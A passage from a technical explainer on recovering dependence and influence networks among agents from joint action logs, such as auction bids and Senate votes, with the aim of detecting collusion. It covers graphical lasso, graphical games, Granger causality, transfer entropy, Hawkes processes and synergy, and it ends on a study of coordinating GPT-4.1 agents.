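These formulas are little help in judging whether 500 rounds are enough. The theorem also requires a penalty of at least 16√(ln p / n), even in the most favourable case. With 20 agents and 500 rounds, that minimum is 1.24, which is higher than any correlation can be, so the graph would be empty. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 would take about 77,000 rounds.

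In practice the method needs far fewer rounds than the theorem requires. Ravikumar and colleagues ran simulations with 64, 100 and 225 agents on grids where each agent had up to four or up to eight neighbours, and repeated each setting 200 times. For a given number of neighbours, the success rate depended almost entirely on n / ln p, as the theorem predicts. By that rule, going from 64 agents to 225 requires only 30% more rounds. The results also suggested that the number of rounds needed grows with d rather than d³, although the paper leaves this as a conjecture.

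For a given number of links, the method needs the most rounds when all the links meet at one agent. This is a drawback for detecting collusion, because a scheme with a single organiser could have this shape.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann ran a larger simulation with 1,000 variables, 1,747 true links and only 600 observations. Their method found 1,109 of the links and added two false ones, out of about half a million possible pairs. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the data were normally distributed and no variable had more than four neighbours in the graph.

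Results on real data are much weaker. Drton and Maathuis applied neighbourhood regression to 804 measurements of 87 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, for which biologists knew of 124 interactions. The estimated graph had 352 links, including 24 of the known interactions. A random choice of 352 pairs would include about 12. Some of the other 328 links may be real but undiscovered interactions, and two genes can depend on each other statistically without interacting. Still, an investigator who treated each link as a finding would have had very little evidence for most of them.

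### Choosing the penalty

With no penalty, almost every estimated weight is nonzero, and the graph for 20 agents has all 190 links. As λ rises, links disappear, usually the weak ones first. Banerjee and colleagues show that in the graphical lasso, an agent loses all its links once λ reaches its largest covariance with any other agent, so the graph is empty once λ reaches the largest covariance between any two agents. In their data on 6,136 genes from 253 samples, the penalty they chose nearly emptied the graph, leaving only 270 genes with any links.

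Cross-validation is the standard way to choose a penalty for prediction. The analyst fits the model to nine-tenths of the log, predicts the remaining tenth, repeats this for each tenth, and keeps the λ with the smallest error. This is a poor way to choose a graph, because a few useless small weights barely harm the predictions, while a penalty high enough to remove them also shrinks the real ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider a case in which only one pair of agents is linked. As the log and the number of agents grow, the probability that the best penalty for prediction gives the wrong neighbours for an agent in that pair approaches 1.

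Friedman and colleagues found something similar with measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells. Cross-validation selected no penalty, which would link every protein to every other. This didn't surprise them with so much data and so few variables, but such a graph doesn't show which proteins depend on which. They also drew the graph at 12 penalties, and one of the sparser versions agreed moderately with a network biologists had published.

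Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead choose the penalty to limit false links:

λ = (2σ/√n) × q

Here σ is the standard deviation of the agent's amounts, and q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/(2p²). For 20 agents, 500 rounds, α = 0.05 and amounts scaled to σ = 1, q is 3.84 and λ is 0.34. In this version of the lasso, the first neighbour enters when its correlation exceeds λ/2, which is 0.17 in this example. This is close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.16 for pairwise tests.

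Under their assumptions, this choice gives at most a 5% chance of joining two groups of agents that have no connection in the true graph. The guarantee doesn't cover false links within a connected group, so it would limit the risk of linking an innocent outsider to a ring, but not the risk of falsely linking A and C when both already depend on B.

Another option is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a graph by how well it fits the log, minus a penalty for each link. Drton and Maathuis warn that it tends to keep too many links when there are many variables, and mention newer versions in which the penalty also rises with ln p.

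Resampling shows which links depend on a handful of rounds. In stability selection, which Drton and Maathuis also describe, the analyst might draw 250 of the 500 rounds at random, estimate the graph at several penalties, and repeat this a hundred times. The analyst keeps a link if, for at least one penalty, it appears in more than a set share of the samples, such as 80%. This is meant to keep out false links. A related method uses the smallest penalty at which the graph is still reasonably stable, to miss fewer real links. If the agents learn or drift over time, it makes sense to draw blocks of consecutive rounds rather than single rounds.

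A stable link can still be wrong. In a long log, the false link from A to D in the blending example would appear in nearly every sample.

### A hundred senators

Banerjee and colleagues applied an approximate version of the method to a real joint action log, the votes of the 100 US senators on 542 bills between 2004 and 2006. They chose the penalty with a formula similar to the one above, at the 5% level.

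Most Democrats had links only to other Democrats, and most Republicans only to other Republicans. The exceptions included Lincoln Chafee, a Republican with links only to Democrats, and George Allen, a Republican who connected his party to the Democrats through Ben Nelson. According to the paper, this fits what politicians and commentators were saying at the time. *An Efficient Pseudo-likelihood Method for Sparse Binary Pairwise Markov Network Estimation* (2017) used a different algorithm on 279 votes from the second half of the same Congress and also found links between Nelson and the Republicans.

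This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows the true graph and it is easy to come up with an explanation for almost any link. For example, Joe Lieberman's only link to his fellow Democrats was through John Kerry, which the paper attributes to Lieberman having been Kerry's running mate in 2004, but Kerry's running mate was John Edwards.

Both papers also recorded every missed vote as a "no". Two senators who were often away on the same days would therefore seem to vote alike, even if they never voted the same way when both were present. An auction log has the same problem if it records an absent bidder as a low bid.

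The votes may also share causes that the table leaves out. *Learning Exponential Family Graphical Models with Latent Variables using Regularized Conditional Likelihood* (2020) linked about 24% of the pairs of senators in the same Congress, but only 6% after allowing for eight hidden variables. The model with hidden variables also predicted unseen votes better.

### Dependence that no pair shows

Some groups escape all of these methods, however long the log. Suppose A and B each bid high or low by tossing a fair coin. C bids high when their bids match and low when they differ. In the +1 and −1 coding, C plays the product of the other two:

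| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each row occurs a quarter of the time. C bids high half the time whether A bids high or low. Every pair of agents is independent in this way, so each pair has zero correlation and zero mutual information, even though any two bids determine the third.

The best weights in a regression of C on A and B are both zero, because neither bid alone makes a high bid by C more likely, and the regression can only add their separate effects. The covariance matrix and its inverse are both zero off the diagonal, so the graphical lasso finds no links either. But by definition, the dependence graph should link all three pairs, because once C's bid is known, A's bid determines B's.

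All the pairwise correlations are still zero if C follows the rule 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. But this requires A and B to choose their bids by fair coin flips. If they each bid high 70% of the time and C always follows the rule, A and C have a correlation of 0.37, which an ordinary pairwise test would detect.

The remedy is to add columns to each regression for the products of pairs of other agents' actions. C's regression then includes a column for A × B, which predicts C's bid perfectly. Ravikumar and colleagues note that such extra variables can represent any interaction among larger groups, but the analyst has to decide which ones to include. With 20 agents, each regression grows from 19 columns to 190. If the logarithmic rule still holds, the increase in columns alone requires only about 80% more rounds, although the new columns also have to satisfy the incoherence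 condition. Detecting patterns among four agents requires another 969 columns per regression, and the regressions would still miss a five-agent rule that leaves every four of its members independent.

Exact copies cause a different problem, which lies in the definition of the graph. Suppose three accounts always place the same bid. Once B's bid is known, A's and C's bids are fixed, so neither adds information about the other. The same is true of every pair, so the dependence graph has no links even though the three accounts always act together. Drton and Maathuis explain that, for discrete actions, the usual ways of defining the graph are guaranteed to agree only if every combination of actions has some chance of occurring, which is not true here. A pairwise test catches identical columns immediately, and the analyst can merge them into one before fitting the graph.

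## Recovering a game when agents respond to one another

A link in a dependence graph has no direction. In the eight-round log, the link between C and D would look the same whether D was avoiding C, C was avoiding D, or each was avoiding the other. Game theory uses a different kind of graph, in which an arrow from C to D means that D's payoff depends on what C does.

Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, try to recover such a graph from joint actions without seeing any payoffs. They stress that its arrows have "no immediate probabilistic implication". Two players can be statistically dependent with no arrow between them, for example when both respond to a third. An arrow can also be missing from the log's statistics if a player never changes its action, because the others then have no change to respond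 to.

### Linear influence games

In a linear influence game, each player i chooses x_i = +1 or −1. The weight w_ij is the pull of player j's action on player i, and the threshold b_i is the pull needed before i prefers +1. The payoff is

u_i(x) = x_i × (Σ_j w_ij x_j − b_i)

If the bracket is positive, +1 is the better action, and if it is negative, −1 is. At exactly zero, the player is indifferent. A joint action is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by switching:

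x_i × (Σ_j w_ij x_j − b_i) ≥ 0 for every player i

C and D fit this easily. Suppose a high bid is coded as +1 and a low bid as −1, both thresholds are zero, and each agent has a weight of −1 on the other. When one bids high and the other low, each has a payoff of 1 and would get −1 by switching. When both bid the same, each has a payoff of −1 and would gain by switching. The only equilibria are therefore high–low and low–high, which are also the only combinations in the log. But the equilibria are the same if C's weight on D is zero, so that only D responds.

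The model assumes that each player acts for itself, so it can't detect an agreement. If C and D had agreed to split the mornings, the fitted game would show two agents that prefer to avoid each other.

### Equilibria plus noise

Honorio and Ortiz treat each round as a separate draw. With probability q, the players end up at one of the game's equilibria, all equally likely. Otherwise they end up at one of the other joint actions, again all equally likely. For n players and N equilibria,

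P(x) = q/N if x is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2ⁿ − N) if it is not

The model requires q to be larger than N/2ⁿ, which makes each equilibrium more common than any joint action that is not an equilibrium. It leaves out how the players reached their joint action. In a legislature, for instance, it covers the final vote but not the negotiations before it.

A game with all weights and thresholds at zero makes every joint action an equilibrium, so it fits any log and predicts nothing. The likelihood guards against this. Let π be N/2ⁿ, the share of all possible joint actions that are equilibria, and let π̂ be the share of recorded rounds that are. The best estimate of q is π̂ (or slightly less if π̂ is 1), and the average log-likelihood per round is then

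π̂ ln(π̂/π) + (1 − π̂) ln[(1 − π̂)/(1 − π)] − n ln 2

A good game has few equilibria, and together they cover many of the recorded rounds. Suppose three players all choose plus in 40% of rounds and all choose minus in another 40%. A game with exactly those two equilibria scores −1.41. A game whose only equilibrium is all plus scores −1.84, and the all-zero game scores −2.08.

Counting the equilibria of a large game is computationally intractable. Honorio and Ortiz recommend an exact search only for up to four players, and linear influence games with four players can already produce 23,706 different sets of equilibria. For larger games, they drop π from the calculation and look for weights under which as many recorded rounds as possible are equilibria. They justify this by showing that games with randomly drawn weights very probably have few equilibria relative to the number of joint actions.

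They then replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth loss. One version is the L1-penalised logistic regression of the previous section, run separately for each player, with the coefficients now read as influence weights. Another fits all the players together, because one dissatisfied player is enough to break an equilibrium. Its loss for a round is

ln[1 + Σ_i exp(−x_i (Σ_j w_ij x_j − b_i))]

Honorio and Ortiz applied the separate regressions to votes in the US Senate between January 2007 and January 2009. Senators were more likely to be influenced by their own party, and Republicans had denser connections than Democrats. Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Joe Biden had very few outgoing arrows, and Obama's only one went to Russ Feingold. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that these four were busy running for president and left daily business to other senior members. That is possible,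 but candidates also miss many votes while campaigning, which makes their voting records poor predictors of anyone else's vote, regardless of their influence. Honorio and Ortiz say that such a model is impossible to validate from voting records and that they do not claim to have found the true direct influences.

### A chain and a triangle with the same equilibria

Different games can have the same equilibria, which is a more basic obstacle than missed votes. Honorio and Ortiz give three examples of three-player games in which the players want to match and all thresholds are zero. In each game, the only equilibria are all plus and all minus.

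| Game | Who responds to whom | If everyone plays +1 and an outsider then forces B to play −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | B to A, C to B | C switches to match B |
| Star | B and C to A | C keeps matching A |
| Triangle | Everyone to both others | A and C are each pulled both ways and become indifferent |

Under the equilibrium-plus-noise model, two games with the same equilibria and the same q give every joint action the same probability. The converse holds if q exceeds N/2ⁿ in both games. Unlimited data therefore identify the equilibria but not the individual influences. A model in which each player independently deviates from the equilibrium with some fixed probability also has this limitation.

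Suppose the chain game generates an unlimited log with q = 0.8. Each unanimous outcome then occurs 40% of the time, and each of the other six about 3.3%. In a logistic regression of A on B and C, both get a weight of 1.24, although A responds to nobody. The regressions for B and C give the same weights, so the recovered graph has all six possible arrows, four of them false. The recovered game still has the correct equilibria. An L1 penalty doesn't remove the false arrows, because B and C are interchangeable in A's regression and the penalty must keep both or drop both.

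The previous section recovered a chain of three agents from its joint distribution because some deviations were rarer than others. B was the odd one out only about a fifth as often as C, because a deviation by B broke two links and a deviation by C broke only one. In the equilibrium model, all departures from unanimity are equally likely, so an analyst can't use them to infer who responds to whom. An analyst can check this assumption in a real log by counting each kind of disagreement. If some kinds are much rarer than others, their frequencies contain information that the equilibrium model discards.

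When several games fit equally well, Honorio and Ortiz prefer the one with fewer arrows, partly because it is easier to interpret. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it isn't evidence that the omitted arrows don't exist.

Some questions can be answered from the equilibria alone. Irfan and Ortiz used these games to look for a small set of senators whose votes force a unique choice on everyone else. According to Ghoshal and Honorio, the resulting set closely resembled the "gang of six" senators of the 2011 debt-ceiling negotiations. If "force" means that only one equilibrium is compatible with those senators' votes, the equilibria are enough to identify such a set. But by that definition, C forces the other two even in the chain game, where nobody responds to C. The table's last column, by contrast, describes an experiment whose results differ between games that produce identical logs.

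### How many rounds the equilibria require

Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, accept this limit and study how long a log must be for the penalised regressions to recover the equilibrium set exactly. Their 2017 paper extends the result to more general noise. The extended result assumes that every joint action has some chance of appearing and that every equilibrium is more likely than any non-equilibrium.

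They also assume that every player strictly prefers its action at every equilibrium. If a player were indifferent, a tiny error in its estimated weights could turn an equilibrium into a non-equilibrium. The chain game violates this assumption because A is always indifferent, but this doesn't matter here because the triangle satisfies the assumption and generates the same data.

Let k be the largest number of players that influence any one player. The 2017 paper states these requirements, up to constant factors:

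| | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Sufficient, if q stays constant as the game grows | k⁴ ln n |
| Sufficient, if q is only a constant multiple of N/2ⁿ | k² ln n |
| Necessary for any method | k ln n |

The k² figure also applies when players deviate independently and the number of equilibria is fixed.

The second row can't be right in general. With 20 players and two equilibria, N/2ⁿ is about 1 in 524,000. Even if equilibria appeared ten times as often, a log of several thousand rounds would usually contain none, so no method could learn them. The error seems to come from a proof step that treats every player as dissatisfied whenever a joint action is not an equilibrium, although the definition requires only one dissatisfied player. The k⁴ result uses the same step. Both sufficient numbers are best treated as conjectures, although the 2016 paper reports exact recovery in simulations for large classes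 of games.

Too little noise is also a problem. Ghoshal and Honorio note that their bound on the number of rounds grows without limit as the noise disappears. The log then repeats a few equilibria, and the players' columns become too similar for the regressions to separate.

### Adding the context of each round

Recovering the arrows themselves requires more information about each round. *Strategic Prediction with Latent Aggregative Games* (Garg and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the round's context, such as a description of the bill that a legislature is voting on.

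1. Each player i turns the context into a private type z_i, which is "latent" because the log doesn't record it.
2. The type determines an initial strategy σ_i, which gives a probability for each action.
3. Each player receives only an aggregate of the others' strategies, the weighted sum Σ_j w_ij σ_j, and adjusts its own.
4. After one or more such adjustments, the players' recorded actions are random draws from their final strategies.

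In the version they use for their experiments, each adjustment is

new σ_i = softmax[σ_i + α(Σ_j w_ij σ_j − z_i)]

where α sets the size of the step and softmax converts any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the three-player example, if a bill appeals strongly to A but leaves B and C undecided, then after one adjustment B has moved towards A in both the chain and the triangle. C has moved only in the triangle, because in the chain it responds only to B, and B started undecided. With enough bills that appeal to different players, we can work out the arrows.

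Garg and Jaakkola prove that an L1-penalised regression can recover each player's neighbours and the signs of their influence when there are two actions and the players adjust only once. The initial strategies are given, so the regression estimates only the influences. The proof also requires that the neighbours' initial strategies are not near-duplicates, that a version of the incoherence condition from the previous section holds, and that the log is longer than a constant times d² ln n, where d is the largest number of neighbours. Under these conditions, the regression includes no false neighbours and finds every true one whose influence is strong enough. As with the theorem of Ravikumar and colleagues, the constant is too large to be a practical guide, since it contains a factor of 6,400 before any allowance for how correlated the players are.

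Their experiments use five adjustments and estimate the types as well, so the theorem doesn't cover them. One experiment used the votes of the nine US Supreme Court justices from 1994 to 2005, with 32 yes-or-no facts about each case as context. In the recovered graph, separate conservative and liberal blocs both influenced the two moderates, Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor, but the moderates influenced neither bloc. William Rehnquist agreed with Kennedy more often than with anyone else, so ranking influence by agreement would have made Kennedy a strong influence on him.

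Garg and Jaakkola count all 18 of their arrows (100%) as correct, compared with 73% and 69% for two earlier methods. But they define a correct arrow as one that stays within a group or goes from a bloc to a moderate, so the score measures agreement with the usual view of the court. A method that drew arrows using only the justices' reputations would also get 100%.

A test on votes in the United Nations General Assembly is less circular, because it measures how well a model predicts votes. A model trained on one set of countries predicted the votes of other countries on the same resolutions with a loss of 0.696, against 0.720 for a baseline that used each country's past voting frequencies. On new resolutions, the losses were 0.852 and 0.865. Both improvements are small, and good predictions don't prove that the arrows are right.

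### Amounts and the reflection problem

Economists have studied the same question for amounts, such as prices or tax rates. The best-known difficulty is the reflection problem, which Manski described in 1993. Suppose everyone in a group responds to the group's average action ȳ, to their own circumstances x_i, and to the group's average circumstances x̄:

y_i = ρȳ + βx_i + γx̄

Averaging over the group gives ȳ = x̄(β + γ)/(1 − ρ). Substituting this back into the formula gives

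y_i = βx_i + x̄(γ + ρβ)/(1 − ρ)

The data determine β and the coefficient on x̄, but that coefficient depends on both ρ and γ. With β = 1, it equals 1 if people copy half of the average action and ignore others' circumstances (ρ = 0.5, γ = 0), or if they respond fully to others' circumstances but ignore their actions (ρ = 0, γ = 1). Shared surroundings make ρ and γ even harder to separate, because such surroundings can move everyone's actions together without any influence between people.

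Manski also pointed out that researchers often don't know who belongs to which group, and concluded that they need to establish this first. de Paula, Rasul and Souza (2019), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, instead estimate the whole network from panel data, which record the same agents repeatedly. Their model is

y_it = ρ Σ_j W_ij y_jt + βx_it + γ Σ_j W_ij x_jt + α_i + α_t + ε_it

Here W_ij is the influence of agent j on agent i, α_i is a constant for each agent, and α_t captures events that affect all agents equally in round t. The important term is x_it, a recorded circumstance that differs between agents and changes over time. In the advertising auction, it might be each advertiser's remaining budget.

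A change in one agent's circumstances directly affects only that agent, so the analyst can trace how the others respond. Suppose γ = 0 and β = 1, B's bid rises by half of any rise in A's, and C's rises by half of any rise in B's. If a change in A's circumstances raises its bid by 1, B's rises by 0.5 and C's by 0.25. A change in C's circumstances affects only C's bid. If the three agents instead formed a triangle, with each responding to a quarter of each other agent's change, a change in circumstances that directly raises C's bid by 1 would raise A's and B's bids by 0.4 each.

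Regressing every agent's action on everyone's circumstances gives a full matrix of such effects, including the indirect ones. In this simple case, inverting the matrix isolates the direct influences. For the chain, the inverse is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The entry in C's row and A's column is zero, so the effect of 0.25 came entirely through B. The matrix also shows the direction of each influence.

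The calculation is harder when agents may also respond to one another's circumstances. If γ = −ρβ, the two kinds of response cancel and a push to one agent affects only that agent, so the network can't be inferred from the data. De Paula and colleagues give sufficient conditions for the data to determine W, ρ and γ together, and these don't require the network to be sparse.

They also explain why the inverse covariance matrix from the previous section is no substitute. Without the circumstances x, that matrix equals

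(I − ρW)ᵀ Σ_ε⁻¹ (I − ρW)

where I is the identity matrix and Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of the random terms ε. Multiplying W by its own transpose creates an entry for two agents whenever a third responds to both, which is how B and C acquired a link in the blending example. Correlated random terms can add further entries.

W contains many influences to estimate from few rounds, so de Paula and colleagues combine the L1 penalty with a penalty on squares. In their simulations, this method found most of the true links with only five rounds of data and correctly set more than 85% of the absent links to zero. Both rates rose quickly with more rounds. Five rounds would still be far too few for naming suspects. Twenty agents have 380 possible directed links, so if 20 were real, a 15% error rate on the other 360 would add 54 false links.

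The main application is tax competition among 48 US states from 1962 to 2015. Earlier studies usually assumed that states respond to the states they border. The estimated network had fewer links than the map of borders and included influences between distant states. Two states linked to the same state were much less likely to be linked to each other than on the border map, with a clustering coefficient of 0.026 against 0.194. The influences were highly asymmetric, and Delaware, a well-known low-tax state, was among the states with the greatest effect on taxes elsewhere.

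## Using the order of actions to find who responds to whom

De Paula and colleagues found the direction of influence by tracking changes in each agent's circumstances. Many logs don't record those circumstances, but most keep the rounds in order. If C's bid on Monday helps to predict D's bid on Tuesday, C can't have been responding to D's Tuesday bid, because D had not yet placed it.

### Lagged regression and Granger causality

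The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a test. Yuan and Shou's *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (2022) explains that A "Granger-causes" B if all the recorded histories predict B's future better than the same histories without A's. For the site with 20 advertisers and 500 mornings, the test has four steps.

1. Regress B's bid on the public information available that morning, B's own previous bids and the previous bids of every agent except A.
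2. Add A's previous bids to the regression.
3. Test whether the prediction errors shrink by more than chance would explain.
4. Repeat this for every ordered pair, since A may influence B without B influencing A.

The regression in the second step is

x_B,t = c + γ · z_t + Σ_k β_k x_B,t−k + Σ_k α_k x_A,t−k + (similar terms for the other agents) + e_t

where k counts the rounds back in time. If all the α's are zero, A's past adds nothing.

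Suppose the analyst uses only the previous morning's bids, and adding A's bid to the regression reduces the squared errors in predicting B's bid by 4%. The regression has 22 coefficients (a constant, the forecast and 20 lagged bids) and 499 usable mornings, which leaves 477 degrees of freedom. The F-statistic is the reduction divided by the remaining error per degree of freedom, which is 0.04 / (0.96/477), or about 20. The threshold is 3.9 for a single test at the 5% level and about 15 after a Bonferroni correction for all 380 ordered pairs, so this link passes both. With five lags per agent, the regression would have 100 lagged columns, and the L1 penalty would be useful again.

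The regression includes B's own past actions to remove slow drift, which can make unconnected agents look linked. It also includes the other agents' past actions to remove indirect links that pass through them, but this works only if the log includes those intermediate agents.

Granger causality tests whether one agent's past actions improve predictions of another's. Yuan and Shou say that A causes B only if changing A could change B, and they show that the test can miss a real influence of this kind. Suppose C and D each copy the bid that the other placed the day before. If C bids high and D bids low on Monday, they swap on Tuesday, swap back on Wednesday, and so on. C's previous bid already predicts its next one perfectly, so D's history can't improve the prediction, even though C only responds to D. The test would therefore miss a cartel whose members take turns on a perfectly regular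 schedule, although a correlation between their bids in the same round would reveal the pattern.

### Transfer entropy for categorical actions

For actions that are not numbers, transfer entropy replaces the regression. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* describes it as the information-theoretic analogue of Granger causality. With one lag, the transfer entropy from A to B is

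T(A→B) = Σ P(b′, b, a) × log₂ [ P(b′ | b, a) / P(b′ | b) ]

where b′ is B's current action, and b and a are the two agents' previous actions. The sum runs over every combination of the three. It is zero if A's previous action doesn't help predict B's once B's own previous action is known. To allow for public information, the analyst adds it to the conditions in both probabilities.

If C bids by coin toss and D does the opposite of C's previous bid 90% of the time, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from C to D and zero from D to C. Their bids on the same morning are independent, so the earlier pairwise tests would not detect the dependence. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends the measure to text by using a language model to calculate how much one user's posts help predict another's.

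Like mutual information, transfer entropy estimated from a finite log is too high on average, so the analyst needs a baseline from shuffled data. Ordinary shuffling can fail completely when the agents are learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. At the 5% level, the test wrongly found influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

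The agents learned by trial and error, choosing many random actions at first and fewer later, so both columns drifted. Shuffling one column spreads its early actions over the whole run and removes its drift, which makes the real column look exceptional next to the shuffled ones.

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend dividing the run into blocks of training time and shuffling only within each block. This is like the earlier method of shuffling among mornings with the same forecast, except that the stage of training replaces the forecast. Shuffling within blocks reduced the false-positive rate to 5.25% and 5.50% in the two games. Discarding the early part of training worked in one game (3.05%) but not in the other (11.8%), and it threw away two-thirds of the data.

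The block method can miss an influence that builds up slowly, and when one of the games had four learners instead of one, 9.8% of the unconnected pairs still failed. The method also assumes that the order of actions within a block doesn't matter. When Yuan and Shou simulated independent populations whose sizes persisted from one step to the next, a correlation test with ordinary shuffling found false links in 30% to 92% of cases.

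### Hawkes processes for time-stamped events

Some logs have no rounds. If advertisers can revise their bids at any moment, the log is a list of events with times. A Hawkes process models the rate at which each agent acts, and lets every event temporarily raise the rates of other events:

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j α_ij Σ_s β e^(−β(t − s))

Here λ_i(t) is agent i's rate at time t, μ_i is its base rate, and s runs over the times of agent j's earlier events. The weight α_ij is the average number of events by i that each event by j directly triggers, and β sets how quickly the effect fades.

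Suppose D normally revises its bid once an hour, C's revisions have a weight of 0.5 on D, and the effect halves every ten minutes. D's rate rises to about 3.1 revisions an hour immediately after C revises a bid, then falls to about 2.0 ten minutes later. The analyst estimates the weights from the log and draws an arrow from C to D if the weight from C to D is positive.

Linkerhägner, Bortolasi and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Minimal Observation Time for Recovering Latent Hawkes Networks* that when influences are sparse and weak, the time needed to recover the network exactly grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. No method can improve on that growth rate. As with Ravikumar and colleagues' theorem, this means that adding agents requires little extra data, but it doesn't establish how many hours of data an investigator needs to collect.

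A positive weight may reflect only a shared schedule. If a forecast comes out at nine o'clock and C usually reacts a few seconds before D, C will seem to trigger D unless the model lets the base rates rise at nine. The same problem can arise with language-model agents because software often wakes them at fixed intervals. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) warns that waking all of them at once can inflate activity, since current agents are too eager to respond. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of reply times on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, uses Hawkes processes as a guide but doesn't claim that one generated the data. Investigators should be just as careful when interpreting an estimated weight.

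### A signal that reaches one agent first

All these methods assume that if A's past helps predict B, then information passed from A to B. Yuan and Shou point out that this assumption can fail when a hidden cause reaches A before B.

Suppose a bulletin rates each day's traffic as good or bad, and the ratings are as unpredictable as coin tosses. A has the premium subscription and receives the bulletin immediately, while B has the cheaper one and receives it a day late. A and B have no contact with each other, and the log doesn't include the bulletin.

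| Morning | Bulletin (not in the log) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | high | low |
| 2 | bad | low | high |
| 3 | bad | low | low |
| 4 | good | high | low |
| 5 | good | high | high |
| 6 | bad | low | high |

From the second morning on, B's bid always equals A's previous bid. In a more realistic version, each agent follows its bulletin 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. B then matches A's previous bid 82% of the time, because the bids match when both agents follow the bulletin (0.9 × 0.9) or both go against it (0.1 × 0.1). The transfer entropy is 0.32 bits from A to B and zero from B to A. A lagged regression also gives an arrow from A to B, and with 500 mornings of data that arrow would pass any reasonable threshold.

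A longer log would not help, because every sequence of bids would have exactly the same probability if there were no bulletin, A bid by coin toss, and B copied A's previous bid 82% of the time. The investigator therefore cannot identify the direction of influence from the bids alone. Adding the bulletin to the public variables would remove the link, but the investigator first has to know that the bulletin exists.

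A hidden signal can create false arrows even when both agents observe it at the same time. If the signal lasts for several rounds and both agents observe it imperfectly, each agent's past actions help to reveal the signal's current state, and false arrows can appear in both directions.

### Coarse time stamps and links within a round

Direction also becomes harder to find when agents respond faster than the log records. Suppose C bids by coin toss every morning and D copies C's bid the next day. In a daily log, C's previous bid predicts D's perfectly. If the log keeps only every second day, each of D's recorded bids copies a bid that is missing, so C's recorded bids no longer predict D's. Yuan and Shou give a similar example.

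Weekly averages would mislead in another way, by hiding who responds to whom. C's and D's averages for the same week share six of their seven underlying bids, so they have a correlation of 0.86, but that correlation is the same in both directions. The previous week's averages explain only about 8% of the variation in D's. Unreliable clocks can even reverse the apparent order. If C's bids take an hour to reach the log and D responds within a minute, D will seem to lead.

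*Causal discovery and inference* describes a partial theoretical remedy, which recovers monthly influences from quarterly data when the influences are linear and the random terms are not normally distributed. These are strong assumptions for agents that may switch strategies abruptly.

A history-dependent graphical model instead includes links both across and within time periods. Duong, Wellman and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Predicting Dynamic Networked Behavior with Graphical Multiagent Models*, write the probability of a joint action a in period t, given the history H, as

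P(aᵗ | Hᵗ) = (1/Z) × Π_i π_i(aᵗ_N(i) | Hᵗ_Γ(i))

N(i) contains agent i and its neighbours within the period, and Γ(i) contains the agents whose past actions affect i. The function π_i scores each combination of actions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Duong and colleagues fitted the model to experiments in which 36 people voted red or blue and could change their votes at any time. Everyone earned money if the vote became unanimous before time ran out, but people preferred different colours, and each saw only the votes of their neighbours in a network. The researchers used this network as Γ and learned the links within each period from the votes. Their algorithm started with no within-period links and repeatedly added the link that most improved the fit, up to ten per person.

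In all 12 settings tested, the learned model predicted votes in unseen trials better than three models that used only the fixed network of who could see whom. In a network with a well-connected minority that preferred red, it was also much better at predicting which colour would win. It was less successful at predicting how often groups would agree, which it usually underestimated. In another network, every model predicted the wrong colour as the more frequent winner.

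These results show that links within a period are useful, but not necessarily that learning them is. Duong and colleagues couldn't compare the learned links with those of the fixed network, because using the fixed network within a period as well would have taken too much computation. When they used the learned links for Γ too, the predictions became worse than those of a similar model with no links within a period.

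Most of the learned links connected people who couldn't see each other but had a neighbour in common, so these links were not signs of direct contact. Duong and colleagues explain that such links can appear even when everyone chooses separately, because the model uses only a short summary of the history, which leaves out some of what people were responding to. Recording the votes every 1.5 seconds instead of every half-second also produced more links within a period in all three networks, because more people changed their votes in the same interval.

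### Synergy among ten guessing agents

An agent's action can depend on a combination of other agents' past actions. In an earlier example, A and B bid by coin toss and C bid high whenever their bids matched, and no pairwise test could detect the dependence. If C instead responds to whether their previous bids matched, a linear lagged regression and pairwise transfer entropy also miss the dependence, because neither previous bid alone helps predict C's bid. Information that several agents' actions provide only in combination is called synergy.

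Partial information decomposition separates it from other kinds of information:

I(A, B; C) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In the example, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is synergistic. If A and B always placed the same bid and C copied it, the whole bit would be redundant, because either history alone would be enough to predict C's bid. Real cases are less clear-cut. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the ordinary mutual informations give only three equations for the four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a definition for one of them. No definition is best for every purpose.

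Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this decomposition to study groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

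The game is difficult because identical agents overshoot together. If the target is 123 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120. If they all then move to 13, the total is 130. The group succeeds if seven agents guess 12 and three guess 13, but nobody can tell them which three should go higher.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented biography. The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

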